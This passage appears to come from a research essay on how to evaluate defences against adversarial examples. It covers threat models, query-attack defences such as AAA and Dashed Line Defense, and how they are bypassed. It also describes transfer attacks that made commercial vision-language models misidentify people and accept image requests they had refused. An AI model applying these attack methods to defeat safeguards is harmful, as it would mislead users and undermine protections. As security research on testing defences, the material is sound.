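The second premise comes from cryptography. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. A design is hard to keep secret and slow to replace, while a key is short and easy to change.

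Carlini and colleagues allow a defender to keep a small amount of information secret if the defender can easily replace it after a leak and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system.

New random numbers drawn for each input meet both conditions, as long as the defence doesn't depend on hiding the distribution they come from. A random vector that the defender chooses once and adds to every output doesn't meet both. Suppose a network's scores for an image are 2.0, 5.0 and 1.0, and the service returns 2.3, 4.8 and 1.4. An attacker with a copy of the network can subtract its scores from the returned ones to get the secret vector. A fixed random seed has the same problem if the outputs reveal its effects.

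DeepFense's threshold meets the first condition, because the operator can change it without retraining. But an attacker who has the defenders and sees which inputs the system rejects can find the threshold by repeatedly halving the range it could lie in, which narrows the range about a thousandfold in ten queries. The defenders' parameters are harder to replace, because this requires retraining up to 16 networks. But an attacker might not need them. Carlini and Wagner broke MagNet by training similar autoencoders of their own.

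Some defences rely on a key. Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy (2018), in *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks*, publish their algorithm and keep only the key secret. *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) uses a key to transform each image before it reaches the network. The operator can replace the key only by retraining the model, which is much slower than changing a password. The paper also assumes that attackers never see the model's output under the correct key, which would exclude every query attack on a public service.

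### Attackers who don't compute gradients

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, looked for evidence that real attackers use the methods researchers study. They found no incident in the AI Incident Database that stemmed from adversarial examples or gradients. They also obtained data from a security company whose deep learning detector for phishing websites was uncertain about 9,000 phishing pages in July 2022. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. They looked more closely at some of the others and found tricks that had been known for decades.

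Attackers may also learn little from a system's responses. The first layers of Facebook's spam detector are meant to block large-scale attacks such as repeated queries. The detector's response is delayed and combines several layers, so a spammer can't easily tell which change helped. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes a similar argument about network intrusion detectors, which outsiders can neither inspect nor easily query. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* reports that query attacks are less effective against real cloud services than research papers suggest.

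This is reasonable evidence that gradient attacks are uncommon, but it could miss the most successful ones. If the detector confidently accepted an adversarial page, that page wouldn't be among the 9,000 uncertain ones, and people don't report incidents they haven't noticed. Apruzzese and colleagues say they can't yet prove that real attackers don't compute gradients.

Attackers can also adapt without gradients. Apruzzese and colleagues examined a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past a hidden detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their expertise. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who replaces gradients with random changes and keeps the best one at each step. Gradients let a tester quickly find inputs that a patient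 attacker might find more slowly. Carlini and colleagues point out that robustness to an attacker with full knowledge implies robustness to one with less, but not the reverse.

The objection doesn't justify DeepFense's main tests either. The attacks in those tests require the victim model's gradients, so the attacker must have obtained the victim model without learning about the defenders that run beside it. Such an attacker is much less likely than an ordinary phisher.

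### Budgets that don't match real threats

Gilmer and colleagues object that most papers on defences study "toy games" with no connection to a particular security problem. They distinguish five kinds of freedom an attacker might have:

- **Indistinguishable change:** The attacker starts with a given input, and nobody may be able to see the change.
- **Content-preserving change:** The attacker starts with a given input and may change it visibly, as long as the content remains.
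- **Non-suspicious input:** The attacker may use any input that looks real to a person.
- **Content-constrained input:** The attacker may use any input with the required content, such as malware that still works.
- **Unconstrained input:** The attacker may use anything.

Small L2 and L-infinity budgets roughly represent the first kind, but many real attackers have more freedom. For example, someone illegally streaming a boxing match has to get past a program that looks for copyrighted video. They can crop the picture or film a television screen, because viewers won't mind as long as they can watch the fight.

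Carlini and colleagues accept that small budgets represent real threats poorly, but argue that a model that fails against small changes will almost certainly fail in more realistic settings too. This is true of the person streaming the match, who can make both small and large changes. The argument is less convincing when an attacker can't make precise small changes, as with road signs or with network traffic, where changing one feature often changes others.

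The objection, though, is about what attackers can change rather than what they know. The person who crops the video is adapting to the matching program. A more realistic test would let the attacker make different kinds of changes, but it should still let them respond to the defence.

### Raising the cost of an attack

Apruzzese and colleagues argue that any attack succeeds with enough resources, so the purpose of a defence is to increase the resources an attack needs. They see value in defences that work only against attackers with limited knowledge, because such attackers are more common.

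Suppose a scammer earns $2 whenever a fake page gets past a filter, and each attempt costs 10 cents. At a 50% success rate, an attempt earns $1 on average. If a simple defence cuts the success rate to 4%, the average falls to 8 cents and the scam loses money.

But finding a way around a defence is largely a one-off cost. If a specialist spends $20,000 on a method that scammers then use a million times, that cost adds two cents to each attempt. If the method restores the 50% success rate, the scam is profitable again. Carlini broke each version of Sabre by changing one line or one setting, so the one-off cost can also be far lower than $20,000.

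A designer who claims that a defence makes attacks take more money or effort should therefore measure both for the easiest attack anyone can find, including adaptive attacks. Few researchers measure either in a useful way. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on adversarial machine learning at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only three gave a cost in dollars, and none included the attackers' time.

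### Defences against query attacks

Defences against query attacks are a good test of this dispute, because the attacker sees only the model's outputs. Many query attacks use the margin, which is the score of the right class minus the highest score among the others. The label changes when the margin falls below zero. The attacker tries a random change to the input, keeps it if the margin falls, and repeats.

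The defender can disrupt this search by returning altered scores that keep the same top class. Users still get the same labels, but the attacker can no longer tell which changes help. This is deliberate masking, because it doesn't remove any adversarial inputs.

A 2022 defence called Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA) divides the possible margins into intervals of length $\tau$. Its linear version reverses the direction within each interval:

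$$D(L)=2\lfloor L/\tau\rfloor\tau+\tau-L,$$

where $L$ is the true margin and $D(L)$ is the margin the attacker sees. With $\tau=6$, a true margin of 5 appears as 1 and a true margin of 2 appears as 4. An attacker who lowers the margin from 5 to 2 therefore sees it rise and rejects the change. An attacker who knows about the reversal can look for a rising margin instead, so AAA's designers also proposed a version in which the displayed margin follows a wave.

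#### Dashed Line Defense

*Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, February 2026) showed that the wave doesn't solve the problem. Each part of the wave can mislead an attacker who looks for a falling margin or one who looks for a rising margin, but not both. The paper's attack looks for a falling margin until it stops making progress, then looks for a rising one, and keeps switching between the two.

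Their own defence divides each interval into narrow strips and takes the reported margin from a high line and a low line in alternate strips. With their settings, true margins of 4.0, 3.9 and 3.8 are reported as 0.60, 4.53 and 0.66, so an attacker who follows the reported margin in either direction is soon misled.

Fu and colleagues tested the defences with Square Attack on 1,000 ImageNet images that the model had classified correctly. The attacker had an L-infinity budget of 0.05 and 2,500 queries per image. The table shows accuracy under attack for one network, WideResNet-50.

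| Attacker's tactic | No defence | AAA, wave | AAA, linear | Dashed Line Defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always look for a falling margin | 1.6% | 52.4% | 73.4% | 72.3% |
| Switch direction when stuck | 5.9% | 36.8% | 22.2% | 71.9% |
| Sometimes accept a worse result | 36.4% | 55.8% | 70.8% | 64.8% |
| Accept worse results less often over time | 58.1% | 55.9% | 61.9% | 60.9% |

Adapting to the defence can help even an attacker who sees only the model's outputs. In the second row, accuracy with linear AAA fell from 73.4% to 22.2% when the attacker switched direction.

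Dashed Line Defense has the highest worst-case accuracy, at 60.9%, but the tactic that produces this figure leaves even the undefended network with 58.1%. The defence therefore adds less than three percentage points, and most of the robustness comes from the attack being slow. More queries or a better search might lower the 60.9% figure considerably. Fu and colleagues describe the result as an equilibrium in which both sides play optimally, but that applies only to the four tactics they tried.

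Their theoretical guarantee is also much stronger against an attacker who doesn't know the defence than against one who does. For a randomised version of the defence, they prove that an attacker who always looks for a falling margin succeeds with probability at most $p^{\lfloor(\tau-\epsilon)/\epsilon\rfloor}$, even with unlimited queries. Here $p$ is the chance that the defence uses the high line, and $\epsilon$ limits how much one step can change the margin. With $\tau=6$, $\epsilon=0.5$ and $p=0.5$, the bound is $0.5^{11}$, or about 0.05%. For an attacker who switches direction, they prove only that the expected number of switches is at least $2\lfloor(\tau-2\epsilon)/\epsilon\rfloor p(1-p)$, or five with the same values.

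#### Gradient confusion

*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, October 2026) proposes another defence. For each query, the defence uses the model's gradients to choose scores that should steer the attacker away from the most useful direction, while keeping the top label and limiting how far the scores can move. On CIFAR-10, with 1,000 queries per image, it reduced the success rate of Square Attack under L-infinity from 99.4% to 30.7%. AAA reduced it to 43.4%.

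Javeri and colleagues also ran two adaptive attacks on an ImageNet network. One averages ten outputs for each query, and the other, called Pendulum, reverses direction when progress stalls. The table gives the attacks' success rates.

| Defence | Averaging | Pendulum | Higher of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAA | 21.9% | 40.5% | 40.5% |
| Random logit scaling | 36.2% | 23.6% | 36.2% |
| Gradient confusion | 24.0% | 30.1% | 30.1% |

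Gradient confusion has the best worst-case result, but neither adaptive attack was designed for it. One attack averages ten sets of scores for the same image, which achieves nothing because gradient confusion returns the same scores each time. The other, Pendulum, comes from the paper on random logit scaling. The ordinary L-infinity Square Attack succeeded 33.8% of the time on the same network, more often than either adaptive attack. This would be a warning sign if the adaptive attacks also used L-infinity distance, but Javeri and colleagues don't state which distance those attacks used.

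To save time on ImageNet, the defence adjusts only 20 of the 1,000 class scores and then rescales the whole list. The other 980 keep their true proportions, and an attacker who knows this might improve the attack by using those scores to guide the search.

It also isn't clear why the defence works as well as it does. On ten CIFAR-10 images, the direction the attacker saw was on average 25° to 28° off the true one. A small step at 28° still makes about 88% of the progress of a perfectly aimed step. Javeri and colleagues acknowledge that these measurements don't establish the cause.

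The stated limitation is about 15% more computing time per query. The defence also affects users who need accurate confidence scores, because the returned probabilities differ from the true ones by an average of 0.58, summed across all classes. This is equivalent to moving 29 percentage points of probability from one class to another. The comparison does not include Dashed Line Defense.

Both defences leave the model's labels unchanged, so they do nothing against transfer attacks or label-only query attacks. Another approach is to track each user's queries and reject those that are too similar to one another, but *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) disputes that these defences are secure either.

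### Evidence from deployed systems

In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (May 2026), Zhang and colleagues tested commercial vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They altered images so that a model would interpret them differently from a person. The model then answers based on its mistaken interpretation, and a user who trusts the model may believe the answer.

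The researchers had no access to the commercial models' parameters, so they used transfer attacks built on public models. Most changes were within an L-infinity budget of 8/255. The table gives three of their results.

| Test | Altered images | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Asking whether a historical photograph is genuine | 8, with five attempts each | Six models called the event fake in 37.5% to 100% of attempts |
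| Asking who a public figure is | 90 | Four models failed to name the right person in 84% to 96% of cases, and named the attacker's choice in 22% to 54% |
| Asking for a new image of a public figure | 100 | One model accepted 86% of requests, after refusing all of them for the unaltered images |

The first test used only eight photographs, so its percentages are rough. Attacks were less effective on images with prominent text, which the models could often read. For pictures of medicine boxes, the researchers raised the budget to 32/255. Some models also revealed the attack by describing the image as they interpreted it. Two of the six models refused to identify people, which protected them in the second test.

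These results weaken the objection about access, because an attacker can compute gradients on a public model and use the altered image on a private one. The results also show a realistic reason to keep changes small, since users may notice an obviously altered picture. But the attackers here were researchers, and Zhang and colleagues discuss attacks by others as a future possibility. Apruzzese and colleagues could still be right about what most real attackers do.

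The attacks weren't adapted to any particular defence, so even a defence that stopped only simple transfer attacks might help. Zhang and colleagues doubt it would help for long, because an attacker can test different versions privately before posting one.

They suggest changing the systems around the models instead, for example by getting models to explain what they see or by using cryptographic checks that tie a photograph to the camera that took it.

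### What designers can claim after a limited test

Carlini and colleagues also set a rule for attackers, who must respect the limits a defence states. If its designers claim robustness only to L2 changes of up to 1.5, a successful attack with a larger change is useful to know about but doesn't refute the claim. Designers who have tested only against limited attackers can therefore make several narrower claims:

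- **Detection of particular attacks.** Rouhani and colleagues can say how well DeepFense detected five named attacks on MNIST, as long as they add that these attacks ignored the defenders.
- **A higher cost for particular attacks.** Javeri and colleagues can say that their defence made Square Attack succeed much less often within 1,000 queries on one CIFAR-10 network. That doesn't show how many queries the best attack would need.
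- **Protection while a secret holds.** Designers of a key-based defence can claim protection from attackers who have neither the key nor outputs produced with it. They should also say how long it takes to replace the key.
- **Fewer successful attacks in a particular service.** An operator can claim this with data from real use, as long as someone checks whether attackers have changed their methods.

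The last claim is a good reason to think that Carlini and colleagues go too far in dismissing every test with an unaware attacker. An operator who can monitor attacks and update the defence quickly may benefit from stopping today's common ones. But a company that installs a detector in a vehicle or drone and rarely updates it can't count on the same protection.
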